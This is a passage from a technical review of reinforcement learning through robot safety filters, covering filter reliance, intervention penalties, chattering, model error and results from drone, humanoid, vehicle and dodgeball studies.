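In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) report the most detailed measurements of policies leaning on a filter. They trained a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, with a model predictive safety filter, rather than a walking robot with a barrier filter. The mechanism should still be similar, because their filter also replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one it can verify as safe.

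In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds, and the policy set the thrust of its four rotors 50 times a second. The reward at each step was exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres from the reference position, so perfect tracking would earn 1 per step and 250 in total. The filter's position limits were 5% tighter than the path's full extent, so a policy that simply followed the path would keep running into them. The filter also limited speed, tilt and rotation.

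The team made three changes to ordinary PPO training:

- The filter corrected every action during training, and PPO stored the proposed action.
- The reward lost w times the squared size of each correction.
- Each run began in a state from which the filter could find a safe continuation.

They trained policies with every combination of these changes, using five seeds for each, and tested them from 100 safe starting points. All three together gave the highest return and the fewest violations during training. Policies trained with both filtering and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in a tenth as many steps as standard training. Each step took about five times as long with all three changes, because this filter solves an optimization problem that looks 20 steps ahead.

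The next experiment varied the penalty weight. For comparison, the team trained other policies without a filter and deducted a fixed amount for each violation. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no deduction | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 82.8% |
| No filter, deduction of 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 | 78.0% |
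| No filter, deduction of 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 67.0% |
| No filter, deduction of 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, w = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, w = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, w = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, w = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 0.22% |

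The policy with the highest return with the filter earned only 31.2 without it, equivalent to the drone tracking perfectly for 0.6 of the 5 seconds and then earning nothing. At w = 10, the average return no longer depended on the filter, and the filtered return was only 3.4 points, or 1.6%, below the best.

Some failures don't show up in that average. Switching the filter off at w = 10 raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50, about what would happen if one flight in twenty earned almost nothing and the others earned about 220. At w = 100 the spread was much smaller, but the policy tracked the path less closely than at w = 10, with or without the filter.

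Every policy violated the constraints once the filter was off, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. With the filter on, no policy violated them in any test. The return measures only tracking, so the unfiltered policies could get high returns by flying outside the limits.

### Why small weights were not enough

In the one-step model of the intervention penalty, any positive weight is enough to keep the policy from relying on the filter while the filter is on. The drone results show that this model leaves out a lot, though they don't contradict it.

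Exploration noise is one omission. With noise of 0.1 m/s, the best average in the wall example was 0.49 m/s at w = 1 and 0.38 m/s at w = 10. At the drone study's other two weights, it would be about 0.58 m/s (w = 0.1) and 0.27 m/s (w = 100). Weights of 0.1 and 1 therefore leave the policy above the limit of 0.4 m/s, and a weight of 100 makes it needlessly slow. The drone's returns follow the same pattern, but the weights match only by coincidence because they multiply different quantities in the two cases.

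The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the correction. Rotor thrusts on a drone this small are fractions of a newton, and squaring a fraction makes it smaller. If the team measured corrections in newtons, a weight of 1 would deduct very little from a step reward of up to 1. The paper does not report how large the penalties were. A designer who copies a weight from another robot should therefore first check how much it deducts in a typical step.

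The one-step model also describes only the best policy for a single state. A squared penalty becomes very weak as the excess shrinks, so training may end with many small excesses. These hardly matter while the filter is on, but once it is off, each moves the drone slightly further from the states it saw in training, and the next proposal is likely to be worse. A drone that tilts too far can lose control within a fraction of a second. The filter limited tilt and rotation throughout training, so at small weights the policy may never have learned to stabilize the drone by itself.

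### Flights with the real drone

For the hardware tests, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new policies in a more realistic simulation with random variations and noise. The policy chose target roll and pitch angles 25 times a second, and an onboard controller tracked them. Each policy made five flights. In each flight, the drone flew a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum possible return was 375.

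With all three training changes, the mean returns were 314.2, 316.1 and 305.5 at weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. A policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 263.5. Adding a penalty of 1 per violation to the unfiltered training raised that to 311.7, so the best filter-trained policy scored only 1.4% higher. The large improvement over the first baseline is therefore better evidence for teaching a policy about the constraints in some way than for training through the filter.

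The team reports no hardware flights of the filter-trained policies with the filter off. The collapse at small weights is therefore a simulation result.

### Fine-tuning cars behind a barrier filter

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, combined an intervention penalty with a barrier filter. Their simulated cars drove through a roundabout and an intersection modelled on real roads in Aachen. At each step, the filter predicts what would happen if all the cars braked to a stop along their routes. Its barrier function is the smallest safety margin during that manoeuvre, so it accounts for the limits on how hard the cars can brake.

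The team started with ten policies that drove fast and collided often, and fine-tuned each on both maps, for 20 runs per method. They used a multi-vehicle version of PPO and stored the proposed actions. They reduced the reward in proportion to how much the filter changed a car's speed and steering. Xu and colleagues use the penalty to restore the lost gradient and to prepare the policy for possible use without the filter.

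With the filter on, the share of actions it altered fell from 13.7% before fine-tuning to 6.1% afterwards. The filter used its fallback braking manoeuvre 0.23 times per 1,000 vehicle steps, down from 3.1.

The team also tested the policies with the filter off. The original policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometre, and those fine-tuned with the filter and penalty had 0.04. Fine-tuning without a filter, on the original reward, reduced the rate only to 0.59. The number of cars reaching their destinations rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the cars did not become safer by standing still.

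A third group, trained without a filter but with a reward based on the same barrier condition, reached about the same low collision rate, so the filter was not essential to the final result. The filter's advantage was that cars using it had no collisions while learning, whereas the third group averaged 0.96 per kilometre during fine-tuning.

Every filtered run included the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much the policies would have relied on the filter if there had been no penalty. Policies fine-tuned with an override filter and the same penalty also ended at 0.04 collisions per kilometre, which suggests that the penalty mattered more than the type of filter.

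These policies had another advantage over the drone because they learned to drive before training with the filter, and their early collisions gave them experience outside the safe set. Even so, 0.04 collisions per kilometre is one every 25 km, far too many for a real car without a filter.

### When leaning becomes dangerous

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter stays on. Their own results support this, since the two policies that did worst without the filter had the highest returns with it. Oh and colleagues judge the policy and filter as one system, and by that standard an unsafe proposed action does no harm if it never reaches the motors. Yang and colleagues plan to remove the filter, so for them the same proposed action is a failure of training.

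The disagreement is mostly about whether the filter will always be active. A deployed filter can briefly stop working, for example when its computer misses a deadline or its optimization problem has no solution and the program passes the original action through. Suppose this lasts 0.1 seconds while the robot is 5 cm from the wall, where the speed limit is 0.1 m/s. If the policy proposes speeds within the limit, the robot moves at most 1 cm. If the policy relies on the filter and proposes 1.0 m/s, the robot hits the wall after 0.05 seconds.

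A designer can guard against this by keeping the filter and also penalizing interventions. In the drone study, the penalty had little downside at w = 10, so it is worth using if there is any real chance that the filter will be interrupted. To check that the penalty has worked, the designer can switch the filter off in simulation, both for whole runs and for short periods near the boundary, and look at the worst runs as well as the average. Counting interventions is not enough, because even rare corrections may prevent a crash.

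## Chattering at the barrier

A policy that relies on its filter proposes the same unsafe action repeatedly. The robot slows down as it nears the boundary if the filter's corrections change gradually, but it shakes, or *chatters*, if they jump from one step to the next. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, warn that rapid changes of command can take a robot outside the conditions in which engineers identified its model, so chattering can itself lead to a violation. Several unrelated faults cause chattering, and a repair for one may not fix another.

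### A persistent policy and an override filter

Suppose a policy proposes moving towards a wall at 1.0 m/s at every 0.1-second step. An override filter passes the proposal if it would leave the robot on the safe side, and otherwise backs the robot away at 0.5 m/s. Starting 0.12 m from the wall, the robot advances to 0.02 m, retreats to 0.07 m and then to 0.12 m, and repeats the cycle. A shorter time step makes these movements smaller and more frequent but doesn't end them. The Go2 in the Princeton trials had a similar problem with its learned override filter.

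A barrier filter with a modest gain lowers the permitted speed smoothly, so the same robot pushes against the limit while its executed speed gradually falls to zero. Constant pushing is therefore harmless for a point robot behind a well-tuned barrier filter. Nakamura and colleagues also wanted smoother corrections from the barrier condition they used on their arm.

Chattering can be violent on a humanoid. In the basketball test in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, the motion that the G1 had to copy took its hand into the ball. The barrier filter held the hand back, and the resulting tracking error drove the policy to reach forward again. The policy trained without the filter thrashed so badly that operators stopped it. The team also saw jerky motion when the robot violated no constraints. Unlike a point robot, a humanoid has to keep its balance through every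 correction, and the policy reacts to the disturbance as well as to the missed target.

### A gain too large for the time step

A barrier filter can also chatter because its gain is too high for the length of its steps. When the robot presses on a flat wall and the barrier condition is active, the filter sets the approach speed to αh and holds it for a time Δt. The distance at the next step is

h − Δt · αh = (1 − αΔt) h

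If αΔt is below 1, h shrinks smoothly. Between 1 and 2, the robot overshoots the boundary, and h alternates in sign while shrinking in magnitude. Above 2, the swings grow until the limit exceeds the speed the policy proposes. The filter then passes the proposal, and the swings stop growing.

The table shows the motion of a robot with a time step Δt of 0.1 seconds and a gain α of 25 per second, so αΔt is 2.5. The policy always proposes 1 m/s towards the wall. Here h is the distance to a line some way in front of the wall, so the robot can cross the line. Negative speeds point away from the wall.

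| Step | h at the start (m) | Speed limit αh (m/s) | Executed speed (m/s) | h at the end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.030 |
| 2 | −0.030 | −0.750 | −0.750 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 1.125 | 1.000 | −0.055 |
| 4 | −0.055 | −1.375 | −1.375 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 2.063 | 1.000 | −0.018 |
| 6 | −0.018 | −0.438 | −0.438 | 0.026 |

The filter intervenes at steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 and passes the proposal at steps 3 and 5. The robot never gets more than 6 cm past the line, but the filter commands backward speeds of up to 1.5 m/s, faster than the policy ever moves the robot forwards.

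At the G1's step length of 0.005 seconds, the same gain would give an αΔt of 0.125 and a smooth approach. The FAITH baselines use gains of up to 5, which would not cause chattering even at 50 steps a second. Chattering is more likely when part of the loop is slow. If a camera updates the distance ten times a second and the filter holds the old value between updates, the effective step is 0.1 seconds however fast the filter runs.

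Some versions of the barrier condition include the step length. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) limits how much h may fall over a whole step, and *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) adds a safety margin that depends on the step. A margin protects the robot but does not necessarily stop the shaking. If the designer moved the line in the example back by 6 cm, the robot would stay on the safe side of the original line but swing about the new one exactly as before.

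### Delay and noise

Delay makes the time-step problem worse. If the filter uses a value of the distance h that is one step old, the next distance is the current one minus αΔt times the previous one. The distance then begins to overshoot when αΔt exceeds 1/4 instead of 1, and the swings grow when αΔt exceeds 1 instead of 2.

Real control loops also have irregular timing. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports timings for a filter on the arms of a remotely controlled humanoid. The loop was meant to run every 20 ms, but its work took up to 36.8 ms and exceeded 20 ms in 461 samples. Solving the quadratic program took only about 0.5 ms. With a gain of 40 per second, αΔt would be 0.8 in a 20 ms cycle and about 1.5 in the slowest one.

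The gain also amplifies sensor noise, because the filter multiplies the measured distance by the gain α. An error of 1 cm changes the speed limit by 2 cm/s at a gain of 2 and by 25 cm/s at a gain of 25. If the error changes at every step, the executed speed does too.

Exploration noise causes a similar flicker during training. If the average proposal equals the limit of 0.4 m/s and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the filter intervenes on half the steps, and the executed speed varies with a standard deviation of about 0.06 m/s. This flicker disappears when the designer deploys the average action without noise, so the policy can chatter more in training than it will once deployed.

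### Two obstacles at nearly the same distance

Many filters enforce the barrier condition only for the nearest obstacle, for example when h is the smallest of several distances. *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions* (2025) notes that such a function has no ordinary gradient where several points are equally near. The filter has to use one of these points, and which one it uses can change at every step.

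Suppose a robot moves straight into a right-angled corner at 1.0 m/s. It is 0.10 m from the corner and 0.071 m from each wall, and the gain is 2 per second. If the filter corrects only for the left wall, the robot moves forward at 0.6 m/s and to the right at 0.4 m/s. That brings it closer to the right wall, so at the next step the filter pushes it left at 0.4 m/s. The robot zigzags and approaches the corner too fast. To satisfy both barrier conditions, it would have to slow to 0.2 m/s and not move sideways.

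One remedy is to enforce the constraint for every obstacle that is nearly as close as the nearest one. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with two round obstacles 0.1 units apart. The filter enforced both constraints at once for the 1.46 seconds in which the robot passed between them.

Another is to merge the distances h₁, …, h_M into a single smooth function:

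h_merged = −(1/β) ln( e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M) )

The soft minimum lies between the smallest obstacle distance and that distance minus (ln M)/β, where M is the number of obstacles. With two walls and β at 50 per metre, the robot loses at most 1.4 cm of free space. A larger β reduces this loss but makes the gradient turn more abruptly from one obstacle to the other, which can bring back the zigzag.

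### Where an action has no immediate effect

A filter can also briefly stop limiting commands. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, using a model fitted to quadrotor data. The state consists of position and speed, the safe set is an ellipse in those two variables, and the command changes the speed. At zero speed, the command has no immediate effect on h, so the barrier condition does not limit it and the filter passes any command unchanged. By the next step, the drone may be moving the wrong way. In simulation, the filtered system left the safe set even with one-millisecond time steps.

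Brunke and his co-authors propose three repairs. First, the filter can follow a known safe controller more closely as the command's influence on h shrinks. Second, the designer can shift or rotate the safe set so that these blind spots fall where the policy is already safe. Third, the designer can replace the curved boundary with several flat ones, though this may shrink the usable region. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) combines several barrier functions with an upper limit on the step length. The joint-limit filter on the Kinova arm should not have this blind spot at its angle limits, because it applies the barrier condition twice, and the joint acceleration always appears in the result.

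### Measuring the shaking

Until 2023, according to Pizarro Bejarano and his co-authors, researchers had described chattering only in words. They proposed the *input rate of change*. If vₖ is the executed action at step k, it is

√( Σₖ ‖(vₖ − vₖ₋₁)/Δt‖² )

This comes to 42 m/s² for the six steps in the wall table and 0.13 m/s² for the same robot with a gain of 2.

The sum grows with the length of the run and depends on the units of the action, so a value for rotor thrusts can't be compared with one for joint angles. It also doesn't distinguish sustained shaking from a single jolt, since one change of 1 m/s gives the same result as a hundred changes of 0.1 m/s. A policy that makes quick, deliberate movements far from any obstacle also scores badly, so the sum is useful mainly for comparing runs of the same task. It covers only the commands, so it can miss how the body responds. For a legged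 robot, joint accelerations, torques and foot forces would be more informative.

### Unwanted resting points and limit cycles

A filtered robot can also fail without chattering, by stopping short of its goal or by circling forever. A higher control rate does not fix these failures, because they occur even in continuous time.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a barrier filter can create new resting points only on the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0. While the filter is correcting the robot, h changes at a rate of exactly −αh. If the robot is at rest, h does not change, so h must be zero. For a point robot, these resting points are the places on the boundary where the controller's velocity points straight into the obstacle. Changing the gain or choosing a different h for the same safe set does not move them.

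Some of these points are stable and trap every robot that comes near. Others are *saddle points*, which a robot reaches only along certain exact paths and leaves after a small nudge. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, if every resting point is one or the other, there is always one more saddle than stable points. Every controller of this kind therefore has at least one saddle, and the best a designer can do is avoid stable points. The robot that halted in front of a round pillar in the post-hoc example was at a saddle. Exploration noise would have nudged it off during training, so training might never reveal that the policy could stall there without noise.

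A *limit cycle* is a closed path that a robot repeats forever. Mestres and colleagues prove that a large enough gain rules out limit cycles in the plane, but in three dimensions they construct one that exists at every gain. In their example, the controller alone would make a point spiral in to its goal, but a ball blocks the way. On one circle around the far side of the ball, the filter cancels the inward motion but not the rotation, so a point that starts on that circle stays on it.

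The planar result assumes continuous time, and it conflicts with the advice from the time-step example. A gain large enough to rule out a limit cycle may also cause chattering on a robot with long time steps.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) uses training to deal with the resting points. The method jointly tunes the controller, the barrier gain, and a weighting that makes the filter correct more readily in some directions than others. The controller is linear, so it sets a velocity by multiplying the robot's position by a matrix. Each training step simulates the robot from 512 starting points with the filter on and computes a loss from its distance to the goal, both along the way and at the end. The program then differentiates this loss through the whole simulation, including the filter. The update rule is designed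 to keep the unfiltered controller stable throughout training.

The team tested the method on a point robot in three simulated layouts:

| Layout | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disk | two unwanted resting points, one of them stable | none observed |
| Around one round obstacle | one stable resting point reported | no stable ones, apparently one saddle |
| Five ellipses in a rectangular area | three stable resting points, one unstable | some remain, all unstable |

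After training, every sampled path reached the goal without leaving the safe set. In the second layout, the counting rule implies that there were two saddles before training, in addition to the stable point that the paper reports.

These results show that training through a filter can change where a robot gets stuck, which tuning the gain alone cannot do. They cover only linear controllers in the plane, and the experiments did not measure limit cycles or chattering. The method sets no upper limit on the gain, so a designer who uses it on a robot whose controller updates slowly should add one.

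### What the remedies cost

Lowering the gain is the simplest remedy for shaking caused by the time step, delay or sensor noise, but it makes the robot slow down earlier and approach the boundary more slowly. If the policy proposes 1 m/s, the filter starts to slow the robot 4 cm from the boundary with a gain of 25, and 50 cm from it with a gain of 2.

A model predictive safety filter can look further ahead. The standard version minimizes only the next correction, so it lets the robot run up to the boundary and then corrects hard. Pizarro Bejarano and his co-authors instead simulate the controller for M steps and minimize the weighted sum of all the corrections it will need:

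Σ 0.85ʲ ‖uⱼ − vⱼ‖², for j from 0 to M − 1

They tested this on a real Crazyflie drone with a conventional linear controller. The controller was set to swing the drone 1.5 m to each side, but the filter allowed only 0.75 m. The table gives means over five flights of 497 steps each. The row labelled "rate penalty" is a one-step filter that also minimizes changes in the command.

| Filter | Input rate of change | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected |
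|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| One step | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step, rate penalty | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |
| M = 2 | 23.21 | 0.45 | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |

Looking ten steps ahead cut the input rate by 80% and reduced the drone's swings near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened on more than twice as many steps, but more gently. In cart-pole simulations, the longer horizon added about 60% to the solving time. Looking ahead also requires a controller that the filter can simulate, which excludes a human operator. The rate penalty slows fast movements even when they are safe.

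Those simulations also showed chattering with an almost exact model, so better modelling alone would not have fixed it.

Designers can also reward smoothness in training. The usual penalty compares each proposed action with the previous proposed action, which helps little when a filter changes the actions. A policy that proposes 1.0 m/s at every step incurs no penalty, even if the executed speed jumps around. The humanoid fine-tuning method compares each proposal with the last *executed* action instead. If the policy proposes 1.0 m/s and the robot executes 0.4 m/s, the policy is penalized for a difference of 0.6 m/s at every step, so the term also works as an intervention penalty. The policy also receives the executed action and a short history of corrections as inputs.

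This method also penalizes interventions directly. Compared with training through the filter alone, it reduced the time in violation by 91% for TWIST2 and 21% for SONIC, and the filter's corrections were smaller. Violation time doesn't measure shaking, but the comparison suggests that running the filter during training is not enough by itself to make a humanoid policy work well with it.

### Smoother behaviour, or more distance from the barrier?

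The drone study of filter-aware training by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues gives the best evidence on whether training removes chattering. They measured the input rate of every policy with the filter on and report reductions of up to 75% in simulation and 35% on the real drone, relative to the policy in the first row.

| Training | Simulated drone | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no deduction | 16.4 ± 17.0 | 237.3 ± 15.9 |
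| No filter, deduction of 1 per violation | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 143.8 ± 5.0 |
| Filter and penalty, w = 0.1 | 9.4 ± 2.9 | 234.8 ± 13.0 |
| Filter and penalty, w = 1 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 199.9 ± 6.0 |
| Filter and penalty, w = 10 | 3.8 ± 3.0 | 154.0 ± 8.7 |
| Filter and penalty, w = 100 | 3.0 ± 3.1 | not flown |

The two columns are not comparable, since the policies output rotor thrusts in one and tilt angles in the other. Within each column, the penalty seems to account for most of the smoothing. At w = 0.1, training through the filter raised the real drone's return by about a fifth compared with the first row but left its commands just as jerky. The smoothest policy on the real drone trained without the filter and only lost reward for violations, so it learned to avoid the states where the filter intervenes.

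This suggests that training reduces chattering mostly by keeping the policy from triggering the filter, and does little to make the policy act smoothly at the barrier. For many tasks that is good enough. In simulation, raising w from 1 to 10 halved the input rate and reduced the return by only 1.6%, so the drone must still have followed most of its path. But the study does not report how close each policy flew to the limits, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from keeping a greater distance and how much from proposing gentler inputs at the same distance.

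A direct test for chattering would give a trained policy a target beyond the boundary, so that it could not do its task by staying away, and would record the executed commands as the robot pushed against the boundary. The closest to this is the basketball test on the G1, in which the fine-tuned TWIST2 policy finished all ten trials. However, that policy also received information about the constraint, so it may have learned to keep the robot's hand away from the boundary.

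Measurements of chattering on legged robots and arms are scarce. Studies of policies trained with barrier filters usually report falls, collisions or task success, and seldom joint accelerations or changes in torque. In the electrical-switching study, the filter intervened on real humanoid arms in 8.45% of eligible control cycles with one panel layout and 26.78% with another, but a human operator gave the commands. The team cautions that these figures reflect how long the arm spent near the boundary as well as where the targets were. The figures also do not distinguish chattering, which would be hundreds of brief corrections, from one long, steady correction. In one round, the filter's geometry check rejected the arm's position for 3,069 cycles, about a minute at the nominal rate. The arm stood still until the operator requested a manual return, so the input's rate of change would have been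 close to zero.

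## When the filter's model is wrong

A barrier filter predicts how fast h will change under each action, and its guarantee holds only if the prediction is right. The robot may respond differently from the model, perhaps because it is carrying a load or the floor is slippery. The filter may have a wrong or outdated position for the robot or the obstacle. The barrier function itself may be unsuitable, so that in some states no available action satisfies the barrier condition. These errors matter more after filter-aware training, because the policy also learns from actions the filter lets through by mistake.

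### How far past the boundary

Suppose model errors can make h fall by up to δ per second faster than the filter predicts. The filter still enforces the barrier condition on its prediction, so the real robot satisfies only

dh/dt ≥ −α h − δ

At h = −δ/α the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall any further. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore keeps

h ≥ −δ/α

With a model error of 0.1 m/s, the robot may end up 2 cm past the boundary at a gain of 5 per second and 10 cm past it at a gain of 1 per second. The larger gain keeps the violation smaller because the filter commands a faster retreat for the same distance past the boundary. At a gain of 5 per second, the filter commands a retreat at 0.1 m/s when the robot is 2 cm past the boundary, which cancels the error.

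The discrete-time bound that Yang and colleagues proved for CBF-RL has the same form. It contains the term μ/(αΔt), where μ is the error from the time steps. If μ is instead the loss from model error in one step, δΔt, the term becomes δ/α.

A designer who knows δ can build it into the filter by letting h fall no faster than αh − δ. This moves the effective boundary inwards by δ/α. The robot then stays out of the forbidden area, but it stops 2 cm or 10 cm short of it when there is no error.

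A higher gain does not reduce the effect of an error in measured distance. If the filter overestimates the distance by ε, it allows an approach speed of α(h + ε). That makes δ equal to αε, so the robot can cross the boundary by ε. An old measurement has a similar effect, because the robot has moved since the sensor took it. On the physical G1 that Zhang and colleagues used for FAITH, the laser scanner updated 10 times a second, while the controller ran 50 times a second and reused the latest scan. A robot walking at 1 m/s moves 10 cm between scans.

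Whether a robot reaches these worst cases depends on its policy. Suppose the gain is 2 and an unmodelled drift carries the robot towards a wall at 0.1 m/s. If the policy always proposes 1 m/s towards the wall, the robot ends up 5 cm past the boundary. Another policy proposes a speed of 2(h − 0.10), which would stop the robot 10 cm short of the boundary if there were no drift. The filter never corrects this policy, and with the drift the robot stops 5 cm inside the safe set. If the reward is highest at the wall and there is no intervention penalty, training through the filter does not encourage a policy to keep such a margin.

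### Errors that grow with the gain

The bound suggests raising the gain, but it treats δ as fixed, and many errors grow with the robot's speed. A walking robot, for example, cannot change speed as soon as the filter asks it to. Suppose its speed approaches the commanded speed with a time constant τ. While the filter is limiting the approach, the distance then obeys

τ d²h/dt² + dh/dt + α h = 0

This is the equation of a damped spring. If the robot starts at the speed limit, it overshoots the boundary when the gain α times the lag τ exceeds 1/4. With a lag of 0.1 seconds, it overshoots at any gain above 2.5 per second.

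The table compares the lag with a steady drift for a policy that always proposes 1 m/s towards the boundary. Each column includes only one error.

| Gain (per second) | Crossing with a drift of 0.1 m/s | Crossing with a lag of 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | none |
| 2 | 5 cm | none |
| 5 | 2 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 10 | 1 cm | 3.0 cm |

A designer therefore has to know which kind of error the robot has before choosing a gain to guard against it.

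### A policy that outran its filter

FAITH's double-integrator task shows what can happen when a policy trains through a filter with too high a gain. The reward favours moving an object past the edges of its safe region, 1 m from the centre. (The task has no units, and the metres and seconds here are for convenience.) The object can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s². In one set of ablations, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO through a reduced-order barrier that ignored this limit.

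At a gain of 0.5, the policy was safe in 99.95% of runs and had a return of −241.39. At a gain of 3, it was safe in no runs and had a return of −187.46. The unsafe policy outscored the best possible safe controller, which has a return of −219.37, because the object spent time in the forbidden region, where the reward was higher.

The stopping distance explains the difference. At 1 m from the edge, a gain of 3 allows a speed of 3 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 3²/2 = 4.5 m. A gain of 0.5 allows 0.5 m/s, which takes only 12.5 cm. In general, the object can stop in time from the permitted speed if

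(αh)²/2 ≤ h, or h ≤ 2/α²

At a gain of 0.5, this holds up to 8 m from the edge, and so throughout the safe region, which is only 2 m wide. At a gain of 3, it holds only within 22 cm of the edge.

The object can cross the edge even if it never reaches 3 m/s. If it starts at rest in the centre and accelerates as hard as it can, a filter with a gain of 3 first intervenes 37 cm from the edge. By then it is moving at 1.12 m/s and needs 63 cm to stop, so it crosses the edge by about 25 cm even under full braking. A filter that accounted for the acceleration limit would have started braking 50 cm from the edge.

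In runs that began too fast to stop in time, the object went an average of 1.35 m past the edge under the trained policy, compared with 0.15 m under the optimal controller. Starting speeds were at most 1 m/s, so if the filter braked fully, the object could have gone no more than 0.5 m past the edge on its first swing. The policy may therefore have learned to build up speed by swinging the object from side to side.

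This experiment shows that training through a faulty filter does not fix the filter, and that a policy can benefit from the fault. It doesn't show that training made the violations more frequent. The reward lies outside the safe set, so a policy trained without the filter would also have rushed at the edge, and the ablation has no matching run in which the team added the same filter after training. A wrong model can cause violations even when the filter is added only after training, as it was on the humanoid, where raising the gain from 0.1 to 5 lowered the safety rate in Walking-Avoid by about 5 points.

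A designer who had only the learning curve would have missed this failure, because the return improved as safety collapsed. Checking the barrier condition on the filter's own model would not have revealed it either. To catch this kind of failure, the designer has to count violations in the full simulator.

### Dodging a ball that the camera may miss

A policy can also learn from a barrier that uses information the policy won't have after training. Yang, Li and Ames (2026), in *PAC-MAN*, studied this by training a Unitree G1 to play dodgeball. In simulation, the ball starts 2 to 3 m in front of the robot and arrives about 0.6 seconds later. The robot succeeds if it doesn't fall and the ball doesn't touch it. A robot that stands still succeeds 4% of the time.

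The team gave the policy one of three kinds of input about the ball. The first was its exact position and velocity. The second was a fixed head camera, with the image reduced to 16 by 9 depth pixels that showed only the ball. The third was a similar camera on a mount that tilted to follow the ball, using the ball's position from the simulator.

They combined each view with four uses of the barrier:

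- The baseline had no barrier and rewarded the robot mainly for keeping its pelvis away from the ball.
- Link-level guidance deducted reward when the most threatened body part violated the barrier condition.
- Joint-level guidance calculated the smallest change in joint speeds that would satisfy the condition, and penalized the size of that change. It also penalized letting the ball come within 10 cm of a body part's protected zone.
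- The last version kept the joint-level filter running at test time, with the exact state of the ball.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The first number in each pair is for throws where the simulator reset the robot afterward, and the second is for throws where the robot had to walk back to its place.

| View of the ball | No barrier | Link-level guidance | Joint-level guidance | Joint-level filter kept on |
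|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 98 / 96 | 88 / 93 | 96 / 95 | 99 / 98 |
| Fixed camera | 86 / 86 | 90 / 89 | 83 / 76 | 97 / 90 |
| Tracking camera | 96 / 92 | 95 / 94 | 91 / 90 | 97 / 95 |

With the exact state, the joint-level barrier gave the best results when the team kept the filter at runtime, but did slightly worse than no barrier when they used it only to guide training. With the fixed camera, the training-only version did much worse, falling to 76% when the robot had to walk back between throws. Either switching to the tracking camera or adding the runtime filter raised that figure to 90%. The filter could do this because it received the ball's exact state, which the physical robot could not measure.

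Yang and colleagues think the policy did badly because it had to learn a whole-body barrier but could not see well enough to apply it. The ten-point drop with the fixed camera supports this. However, joint-level guidance did not beat the baseline in any of the six conditions, even with perfect information, so poor vision may not be the only problem. Differences of a few points may also be chance, since the team reports one checkpoint for each setting and no spread between training runs. With link-level guidance, for example, the fixed-camera policy scored 90% after resets, and the policy with the exact state scored 88%.

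The G1 that learned to climb stairs also trained with a barrier that used information the robot later lacked, and it climbed well. The difference is probably that the robot can feel a stair through its legs and the next one is usually the same size, whereas it has no information about a ball outside the camera's view.

This experiment tests the intervention penalty more than filtering in training. The paper calls the joint-level guidance "reward-only", which suggests that the training program calculated corrections without applying them. The experiment also tests the policy's perception rather than the filter's, because the filter always had the ball's true position. Testing the runtime filter with the camera's estimate would show how much of its advantage remains.

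For the physical robot, the team chose link-level guidance with the fixed camera and no filter. The robot dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand. With so few throws, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Training had included missing pixels, depth errors and moments when the whole ball disappeared. If the real tracker lost the ball, the policy received an empty view to keep it from dodging a ball that wasn't there. However, this means the robot may stand still when a ball is coming.

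### Barriers with a margin for error

A *robust* barrier function allows for model error in the barrier condition. The filter subtracts the largest drop in h that the error could cause:

predicted dh/dt − worst-case error ≥ −α h

A single fixed bound on the model's error has to cover the worst situation, which makes the robot too cautious in all the others. Early work on reinforcement learning with robust barriers tried to estimate the error while the robot was running.

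In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) used a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to estimate the error in the filter's model and the uncertainty of that estimate. Their filter guards against every error within a chosen number of standard deviations of the estimate. They trained policies through it for a simulated wheeled robot on a slope and a car in a line of traffic, and saw no violations in either task.

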